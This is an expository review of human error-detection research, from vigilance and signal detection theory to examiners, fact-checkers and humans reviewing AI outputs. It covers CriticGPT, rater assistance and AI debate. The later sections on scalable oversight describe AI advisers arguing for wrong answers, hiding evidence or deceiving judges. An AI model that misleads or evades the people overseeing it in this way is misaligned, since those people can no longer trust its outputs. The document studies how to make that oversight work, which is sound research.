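In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

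People can miss rare things even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among overlapping objects, a simplified version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. Participants also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

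Some of these misses could be accidental key presses, because a person who has pressed "no" fifty times may press it again before noticing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared. But when Wolfe and colleagues let people correct their answers in a search of more realistic baggage images, they still missed many more targets when targets were rare. A later experiment with radiologists supports Wolfe's finding. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the normal workload at a clinic, where cancer was rare, and also showed them in a test session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the test.

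Experiments with many errors may therefore make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this possibility in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. Taib and colleagues used 60 cases, of which 40 were cancers. In the Swedish trial, the proportion of cancers was about eight in a thousand.

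### Signal detection theory

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how well they can tell bad items from good ones and how much evidence they want before rejecting an item. Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, separates these two factors.

Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is, expressed as a number x. For good items, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bad items the curve has the same shape but an average of d′, pronounced "d prime". This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity. (Doctors use the same word for the share of cancers caught, which is a different quantity.) The reviewer rejects every item whose x is above a threshold, c. The results are

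catch rate = Φ(d′ − c)
false alarm rate = Φ(−c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

An ideal observer sets the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Let p be the share of bad items, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of rejecting a good one. An impression of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. The observer should reject the item when

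p × M × e^(d′x − d′²/2) > (1 − p) × F.

Solving for the value of x at which the two sides are equal gives the best threshold:

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)].

In this example, sensitivity is 2 and missing a bad item is as serious as rejecting a good one. If half the items are bad, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1. The observer catches Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the bad items and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of the good ones. If one item in a hundred is bad, the logarithm is ln 99, or about 4.6, so the threshold rises to 1 + 2.3 = 3.3. The observer then catches Φ(−1.3), or about 10 per cent, of the bad items and wrongly rejects only 0.05 per cent of the good ones.

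The observer's eyesight hasn't changed, so bad items still look two units worse than good ones on average. Only the threshold has risen, which lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. If the observer's eyesight had got worse instead, the catch rate would have fallen but false alarms would have risen. With half the items bad, for example, a drop in sensitivity from 2 to 1 would change the catch rate from 84 to 69 per cent and the false alarm rate from 16 to 31 per cent. Researchers can therefore tell the two causes apart if they record false alarms as well as catches.

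When errors are rare and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, careful checking is barely better than approving everything without looking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are bad. With the threshold at 3.3, an ideal observer would miss nine out of ten bad items and make about 95 mistakes in total. With the threshold left at 1, the observer would miss only 16 bad items but reject 1,571 good ones. Someone who approved everything would make 100 mistakes.

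Changing the costs changes the answer:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Bad items caught, out of 100 | Good items rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 times | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

A reviewer's threshold for rejecting an AI finding depends on the consequences the reviewer personally faces. If wrong rejections draw complaints and wrong approvals go unnoticed, the reviewer has a reason to set a high threshold, even when a missed error could seriously harm a patient.

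The same equations apply roughly to the Swedish trial if we treat each group's whole screening process as one observer. Sensitivity in this sense is about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it. In both groups, the threshold is the one an ideal observer would choose if missing a cancer were about 17 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. This suggests that AI helped the programme tell cancers from healthy tissue without making it more or less willing to recall women. The calculation assumes that impressions follow the two bell curves, which we can't check from these totals.

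The British specialists' results look different. With the tool, they caught fewer of the cancers it had missed, but they also raised fewer false alarms about the healthy women it had marked. A higher threshold would produce both changes. However, the catch rate fell more than the drop in false alarms would predict, so the specialists may also have become somewhat worse at telling the cases apart. This comparison is approximate because it combines two different sets of cases.

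Rarity can affect more than the threshold. The theory assumes the reviewer has taken in the whole item, but someone who stops searching early may never see the target. Similarly, later research on the vigilance decrement found that people often raise their threshold as a watch goes on, but their sensitivity can fall too, especially when events come quickly and they have to hold something in memory.

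### Planted images in baggage screening

Airport screeners look for weapons that hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and a message then shows that the picture was a test. The software also alerts them when they miss one. Supervisors can use the results to estimate how often each screener catches a threat, which they could not do from real weapons alone.

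Planted images may also lower a screener's threshold. In the example above, raising the share of bad items from one in a hundred to one in ten would lower the ideal threshold from 3.3 to 2.1 and raise the catch rate from 10 to 46 per cent. False alarms would rise from 0.05 to 1.8 per cent, so staff would have to search more bags by hand. Treating a miss as ten times as bad would have almost the same effect.

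Planting pictures of threats works only if screeners respond to them as they would to real threats. An ideal observer who cared only about real weapons would ignore the tests, because planted pictures add no weapons to the bags. Real screeners may respond because they get used to finding things or because a missed test counts against them. They could also learn to recognise signs of an inserted picture, and then score well on the tests while missing real weapons.

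Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice on images with many targets and full feedback, followed by longer periods with few targets and no feedback. The bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. The threshold stayed lower during the longer periods, and people caught more of the rare targets.

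## Examiners and fact-checkers thinking aloud

Exam boards test their examiners much as airports test their screeners. WJEC's *Marking quality assurance process* describes how the Welsh exam board adds seeded items to each examiner's live work. These are answers whose correct mark senior examiners already know. If the board stops an examiner, the examiner must discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark further items before starting again. Seeded items show whether an examiner's marks are right. To learn how examiners arrive at their marks, researchers have asked them to think aloud, and others have done the same with professional fact-checkers.

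### Five ways to mark an answer

Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, recorded twelve experienced examiners as they marked GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England and Wales take at about 16. Six marked a mathematics paper, on which particular answers and steps earn points. The other six marked a business studies paper, using a scheme that describes levels of quality. All twelve marked three samples in silence to get used to the paper, then thought aloud as they marked a fourth sample of five scripts. Suto and Greatorex identified five strategies in the transcripts.

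| Strategy | What the examiner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a short answer with the one in the mark scheme | "61.49 instead of sixty-nine pounds seventy, so no marks there" |
| Scanning | Searches the whole answer space for one key detail | "I can see a four sixty-eight. Whoopee!" |
| Evaluating | Reads for meaning and judges whether the answer is true | "Only a simple answer: one mark" |
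| Scrutinising | Works out what the candidate was trying to do | Deciding whether a finance director counts as a decision-maker |
| No response | Looks again at a space that seems blank | "Blank: nothing" |

Matching requires no understanding of the subject, because the examiner only compares letters, numbers or single words. Scanning can be mechanical too, but an examiner who scans for a step in a calculation has to understand what the candidate wrote. To evaluate or scrutinise an answer, examiners use subject knowledge, teaching experience and advice from senior examiners, and they may read the answer several times.

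When a short answer matches the mark scheme, examiners award the marks at once. Otherwise, they may read the candidate's working or look for a valid alternative that the scheme left out. Checking matching answers less closely makes sense in an exam, where a correct final answer is usually good evidence of correct reasoning. It would be risky with AI outputs, because those with hidden defects can look correct and would then get the quickest check.

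### When examiners switch

An examiner's choice of strategy depends on the question, the mark scheme and the answer itself. On the same question, an examiner might use matching for a strong answer and evaluating for a weak one. Suto and Greatorex suggest that some judgements are slow and deliberate at first but become fast and automatic as examiners gain skill, much as chess masters learn to see the strength of a position at a glance.

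The same change could happen when an examiner has gained only confidence. Several examiners worried that some colleagues sped up on certain questions before they were ready. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest that speeding up too early is most dangerous when examiners get little feedback on the marks they award. Seeded items give examiners some of this feedback.

Suto and Greatorex aimed to identify the strategies, not to measure their accuracy. They think many people with little experience could use the simpler ones, which would mean that experience matters most for long or unexpected answers. Their study could not test this because all twelve examiners were experienced.

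Victoria Crisp, a researcher at the same exam organisation, looked for links between what examiners do and the marks they give. She recorded six examiners marking geography papers for A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18. *Comparing the decision making processes involved in marking between examiners* reports that thorough reading, comparisons and positive comments seemed important for avoiding overly harsh marks. The analysis was tentative, and an examiner may make more positive comments because they are already inclined to give a high mark. Crisp's recordings also captured personal, emotional and social reactions, which can't be seen in the marks. *Do assessors pay attention to appropriate features of student work* lists these reactions alongside reading and evaluation.

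Crisp also checked whether thinking aloud changed the marks, by having examiners mark a few scripts again. According to *Researching the judgement processes involved in A level marking*, thinking aloud made little or no difference. Marking was slightly more consistent with it for short and medium-length answers and slightly less consistent for essays, but these differences could have been due to chance.

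### Leaving the page

Examiners usually have everything they need in the script and the mark scheme, but fact-checkers often have to look elsewhere. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford University students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. They chose historians because judging sources is central to a historian's training. The researchers let participants go anywhere on the internet and told them to do what they normally would.

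In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations, one mainstream and one a small breakaway group. In another, they judged minimumwage.com, a website that warned against higher wages. It belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which called itself a nonpartisan research organisation but was created by a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels. In a third, they had to find out who paid for a lawsuit about teachers' job security.

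| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the breakaway group's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the institute behind it | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find the name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

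The fact-checkers succeeded on the first two tasks through what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They left an unfamiliar page after a quick look and opened new tabs to read about it elsewhere. Most of the historians and students read vertically, moving up and down the page to judge its design, tone and references. Four-fifths of the students did not try to find out who was behind minimumwage.com in their first five minutes on the site.

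Fact-checkers were not always faster. In the lawsuit task, the students found a name before the fact-checkers did, but 15 of the 25 students either relied on doubtful sources or never found the right name. The fact-checkers spent longer reading the list of search results before they clicked on anything, and then confirmed the name elsewhere. They used some of the time they saved by ignoring most of the text on a page to choose what to read.

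### One article judged two ways

The breakaway group in the bullying task was the American College of Pediatricians, which had between 200 and 500 members. It split in 2002 from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had 64,000 members, because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Its article, "Bullying at School: Never Acceptable", advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as especially likely to be bullied.

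One historian read the article closely without leaving the page. She noticed a scientific abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name, and compared the site to WebMD, a popular medical website. She concluded that the article was probably "pretty reliable" because she assumed, without checking, that an expert had written it and other experts had reviewed it.

One of the fact-checkers spent eight seconds on the site before searching for the organisation's name. On Wikipedia, he read about the split and found links to newspaper and civil-rights reports. After a minute and twenty seconds, he went back to the article and stopped at the statement that no group should be singled out. He now read it as an objection to programmes that protect gay pupils, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. He reached his conclusion in less than two minutes. Lateral reading also helped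 him read the article more closely, because he knew what to look for.

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while 60 per cent of the students chose the College. Five of the ten historians would not choose between them. Seven mentioned the article's references, and several took them as a reason to trust it, although four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group. Users in Miroyan and colleagues' study of search chatbots seem to have responded to citations in much the same way.

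The groups were small, and two of the historians read laterally much as the fact-checkers did. The scoring also favoured lateral readers, since a participant could get full marks for minimumwage.com only by finding out who had created it. Knowing that a lobbying firm runs a website is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether its claims about wages are true.

The study describes what experts do but does not test whether other people can learn to do it. Telling people to open a new tab would probably not be enough. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed its name with a space in the middle, got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up. Wineburg and McGrew argue that lateral reading also depends on knowing how search engines work and which sources to trust. A trial of any training would need to test people on unfamiliar websites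 and retest them months later.

Some fact-checkers quoted in *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to explain how they finally reached a verdict and mentioned instinct or gut feeling. When the researchers pressed them, they pointed to the evidence. Ericsson and Simon would treat these later explanations with more caution than the comments Wineburg and McGrew recorded while people were searching. At one fact-checker's organisation, colleagues review one another's work and settle verdicts together, which helps to limit individual bias.

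### Turning spoken thoughts into a checklist

In *Think Together and Work Better*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2025) tested whether a machine could check for the things experts say they look for. They used a system called InteractEval, which they had first described in 2024. Four people with expertise in journalism or language read sample summaries of news articles and said what mattered for qualities such as coherence. Four language models listed considerations based on the same material. Another model, GPT-4, then sorted all the ideas into themes and turned them into yes-or-no questions.

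To score a new summary, a model answers each question, and the system converts the share of yes answers to a scale from 1 to 5. If the conversion is a straight line,

score = 1 + 4 × (yes answers / questions).

The checklist for coherence has nine questions, so seven yes answers would give a score of about 4.1. But three of the nine are about the level of detail, with slightly different wording. A summary with no other fault could get three noes for one uneven passage and fall from 5 to about 3.7. How much each fault counts therefore depends on the choice and wording of the questions.

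In two trials on a standard set of summaries, InteractEval's scores had average rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.73 with human scores, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.63. Chu and colleagues conclude that people contribute more to judging coherence and fluency, and models contribute more to judging relevance and factual consistency with the source. However, none of the differences between checklists from people and checklists from models was statistically significant. The evidence for combining the two is better, because the combined checklist clearly beat both the one from several people and the one from several models on factual consistency, though not on the average of all four qualities.

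The experts were also not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. They had already seen each summary's score and had to explain why they thought it had received that score. This may produce useful criteria, but it does not show how an expert would have judged the summary. The models' lists are even less like a record of thinking, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term only for convenience.

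Later work on checklists is mixed. *AutoChecklist* (2026) collects five ways to generate checklists in one software package and argues that simple yes-or-no answers make automatic scoring easier to interpret. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists brought two models closer to human judgements but moved a third model further away.

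### Teaching assistants reviewing AI comments

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, held 20 think-aloud sessions with five experienced teaching assistants from an economics course at an American university. The teaching assistants compared comments they had already written on student essays with comments written by a language model. Several realised that they had missed a student's mistake or overlooked evidence that a student had met a requirement. They worried that the AI would invent things, and most wanted to make their own judgement before seeing its suggestions.

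The researchers then built a tool that highlights relevant sentences in an essay, judges whether the student has met each requirement and drafts a comment. The comment boxes start empty, so an assistant has to choose to insert a draft. Eleven assistants used the tool in a trial with 354 students. They reversed 11.3 per cent of the AI's judgements and kept the rest. In interviews, they said they had made up their own minds first and used the AI as a second opinion.

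They may not always have judged independently. The tool displayed the AI's judgement from the start, and the logs cannot show whether they made up their own minds before reading it. One assistant was glad that the AI tended to be too strict, because if it wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something." An assistant who always judged independently would have less reason to worry about wrong approvals.

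The researchers also had an expert check 2,100 of the AI's judgements on a sample of essays, and the expert agreed with 84.6 per cent of them. If the same error rate applied to all the essays, about 15.4 per cent of the AI's judgements were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, the assistants would have left 4.1 per cent of all judgements wrong, or about a quarter of the AI's errors. This estimate is rough because another expert might have disagreed with some of the first expert's verdicts.

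Students who received the AI-assisted comments improved their essays by half a standard deviation more than those who didn't, but did no better on a later test. The same kind of AI judge that had identified gaps in the first drafts also scored the final drafts. If it misread a requirement in the same way both times, students could have gained credit for following its mistake. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the tool as without it.

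### When teachers leave the AI's words alone

Teachers often pass on AI feedback unchanged. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments that 117 teachers had reviewed. The teachers left 77.8 per cent of the comments unchanged, and about half the teachers never edited one. Edits usually made the comments shorter.

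The teachers had marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything, so those who left drafts unchanged were not necessarily rubber-stamping them. They were accepting the AI's wording more than its verdict. Many may also have reviewed only a few drafts. A teacher with a 22 per cent chance of editing each draft would have a 47 per cent chance of leaving three in a row unchanged (0.778³). Nobody can tell from the logs whether a teacher read a draft and liked it or didn't read it at all.

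Other teachers have been more critical. In a survey reported in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 42 per cent of teachers found the AI's feedback not useful, and 18 per cent of all those surveyed called it incorrect or misleading. Teachers often ignored or adjusted its scores because the AI used different scales for different pupils or took off points for things the task had not asked for.

Teachers would find a small, steady bias much harder to notice. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks on handwritten university exams and found a correlation of 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 higher on average. Adding the same amount to every mark doesn't change the correlation, so even a perfect correlation could hide such a bias. No single mark would look wrong to a teacher, yet some students just below a grade boundary would end up above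 it.

### What the question makes people look at

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They tested the design in think-aloud sessions. The first three participants had to say whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, and they often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. The next two participants paid more attention to the AI.

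Asking reviewers "Is this claim true?" instead of "Is the AI right?" might lead them to start from the evidence rather than the AI's answer. This is only a hint, because so few people took part and two things changed at once.

In the main experiment, 208 people without specialist training each reviewed eight verdicts. They accepted 73.4 per cent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. They also accepted more verdicts when the AI was more certain (63 per cent against 47), although the researchers had balanced the items so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, but fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation (55 to 57 per cent, against 83 per cent without one).

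The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones would not bias participants. This also removed the information that professional fact-checkers look for first, and it made lateral reading difficult. Participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format, language and use of statistics. Some took numbers as a sign of a respectable source, much as the historians had been impressed by references.

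### Without a mark scheme or a supervisor

Examiners can match an answer in seconds because somebody has already written down the correct one. Most AI outputs that need a human reviewer have no answer key, so the reviewer must rely on evaluating and scrutinising, which take the most time and knowledge.

A written standard can help. Lu and colleagues spent months refining the essay requirements with the course instructors. They made the requirements clearer for the second assignment, and assistants reversed an average of 0.7 AI judgements per first draft, down from 4.7 on the first assignment. The second assignment may also have been easier to judge. Despite detailed requirements and weekly meetings, assistants still interpreted some requirements differently. When an essay had to offer a "thoughtful and well-reasoned solution", one assistant expected a full explanation of why the solution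 would work, while another only expected the student to name one.

Supervision also gives examiners a chance to learn from their mistakes. WJEC's senior staff review each examiner's marking and can adjust the marks or have someone mark the scripts again. Many reviewers of AI outputs have nobody checking their verdicts this way.

Fact-checkers have a different advantage, because they can look up a website's owner and read what other people may have written about them. An AI answer has no comparable author. Knowing which company built the model is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is right, so the reviewer has to check the claims one by one. Reviewers can search the web to check public facts, but not to find what an AI summary has left out of a private contract.

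## Judges helped by AI critiques, evidence and debates

A reviewer who cannot check an answer alone might be able to do so with help from another AI system. One model can criticise another's answer, an assistant can gather evidence for the reviewer to read, or two models can argue opposite sides in front of the reviewer, whom debate researchers call the judge. With any of these forms of scalable oversight, the reviewer may accept the helper's mistakes instead of the original model's.

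### Critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, so that the errors were known in advance. Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them, and OpenAI used their ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

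In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2".

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

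The cost was invented faults. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and longer critiques contained more of both real and false problems. The researchers therefore had it write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

score = reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

Raising k is much like lowering the threshold in signal detection theory, because the critic catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Training improved the critic differently, in that CriticGPT missed fewer errors than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training and a larger share of its complaints were true, which is what greater sensitivity would produce.

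Some contractors started from a critique drafted by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's own. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors were better at removing invented faults than at finding faults CriticGPT had missed.

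CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people notice errors, because the contractors saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a critique may make people readier to agree with it.

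McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would produce a better model. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that averaging would not remove. The code in their study was also short compared with what agents write now.

### Evidence without a verdict

In a later Google DeepMind post, from 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described two approaches to the problem of human-AI teams that do no better than the AI alone. In *rater assistance*, a person works with an AI helper. In *hybridisation*, people and an AI rate items separately, and the researchers choose whose verdict to use for each item.

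In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Specially trained fact-checkers had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

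The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Crowdworkers were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Giving those sentences to people improved overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

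to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then gave separate groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual workers were right about the 280 difficult sentences. The 45 per cent figure is an estimate from the other published numbers.

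| Help provided | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Workers also relied too much on the AI when they saw its overall verdict and confidence without reasoning. The effect of showing the verdict alone was too small to be statistically reliable. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

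Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger that a rater is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation and always defers to it. In the experiment, warnings that the AI could be misleading did not prevent this, and neither did a bonus for accuracy. When the researchers offered the bonus, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI had got wrong.

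Another group saw two arguments from the AI, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This one-round debate caused no measurable overreliance, but accuracy was only 64.9 per cent. The workers had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and they may have ignored it.

In another round, the majority verdicts of workers who had the quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the researchers invited people who had taken part before. When the researchers retested this more experienced pool, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tested an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it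 had begun to make them less accurate.

### Debates about short stories

The case for debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one model makes a false claim, the opposing model has an incentive to show that it is false, and the judge only has to follow the exchange.

Early results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Professional writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to each question and chose quotations to support it. Crowdworkers had 90 seconds to pick an answer. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0 per cent of the time with only the story, 73.3 per cent when they also had the quotations, and 71.7 per cent when they also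 had both the quotations and the arguments.

In a follow-up survey, 51 of 91 workers said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after being misled. Those who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

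The writers in that experiment did not respond to each other's arguments, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). In one story, an alien ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed. The wrong answer was that it was taking them to bounty hunters. The writer defending that answer argued that the ship's concern for the passengers' condition was typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

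Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.2 per cent after reading arguments and rebuttals, but the difference was not significant. In a survey after the pilot, judges said they looked for the argument that "made the most sense" and for logical inconsistencies. Many used quotations to rule an answer out rather than to confirm one, and several chose the more detailed answer. Some avoided abstaining because they did not want to seem indecisive, so some answers in such data may be guesses.

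Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a much better result with similar stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after a *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

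At every turn the judge stated a probability for each answer. The final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at 80 per cent would lose 0.32 points if right and 2.32 if wrong, while another round cost only 0.05. Even so, a third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. This gave the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

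In 46 per cent of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52 per cent of mistakes came from an adviser hiding the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. Their test with GPT-4 as the debater found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest this may be because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) adds some support, since human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated.

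The experiments on stories differ in what judges could do alone. Parrish's judges could search the story, so the arguments could add less. Michael's judges started close to even odds and depended on what the debaters showed them. No group in Michael's experiment saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed to the 84 per cent. In both Parrish's first experiment and the one at Google DeepMind, quotations helped and arguments did not.

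### Debates about facts people already have views on

People often bring their own beliefs to judging AI outputs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease, such as whether home-made masks work less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of questioning either a single GPT-4o adviser or two that debated each other. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

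The single adviser did the most harm to people who started with the correct answer. When it argued against them, only 49.3 per cent kept their answer. People with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates. Sceptics improved with both methods, and their results did not differ significantly between the two.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, which have a single adviser, they scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50 per cent.

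In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger flight. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but was about 50 per cent after consultancy.

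Some of that rise may be luck, because a group that starts below 50 per cent on a two-way choice will tend to move towards 50 if people guess again. A separate group that read debates before a discussion gives better evidence of a real gain, because it started at 52.0 per cent and reached 63.0, though this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. When the researchers instead combined judges' separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent.

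Here, unlike in the studies of programmers, more confident verdicts were more likely to be right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of verdicts after a debate were right. Among the roughly 28 per cent of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0 per cent were right.

| Study | Debate compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
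| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story and quotations | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Jain and colleagues | Unaided web research | 67.3% | 64.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 48.8% | 57.6% |

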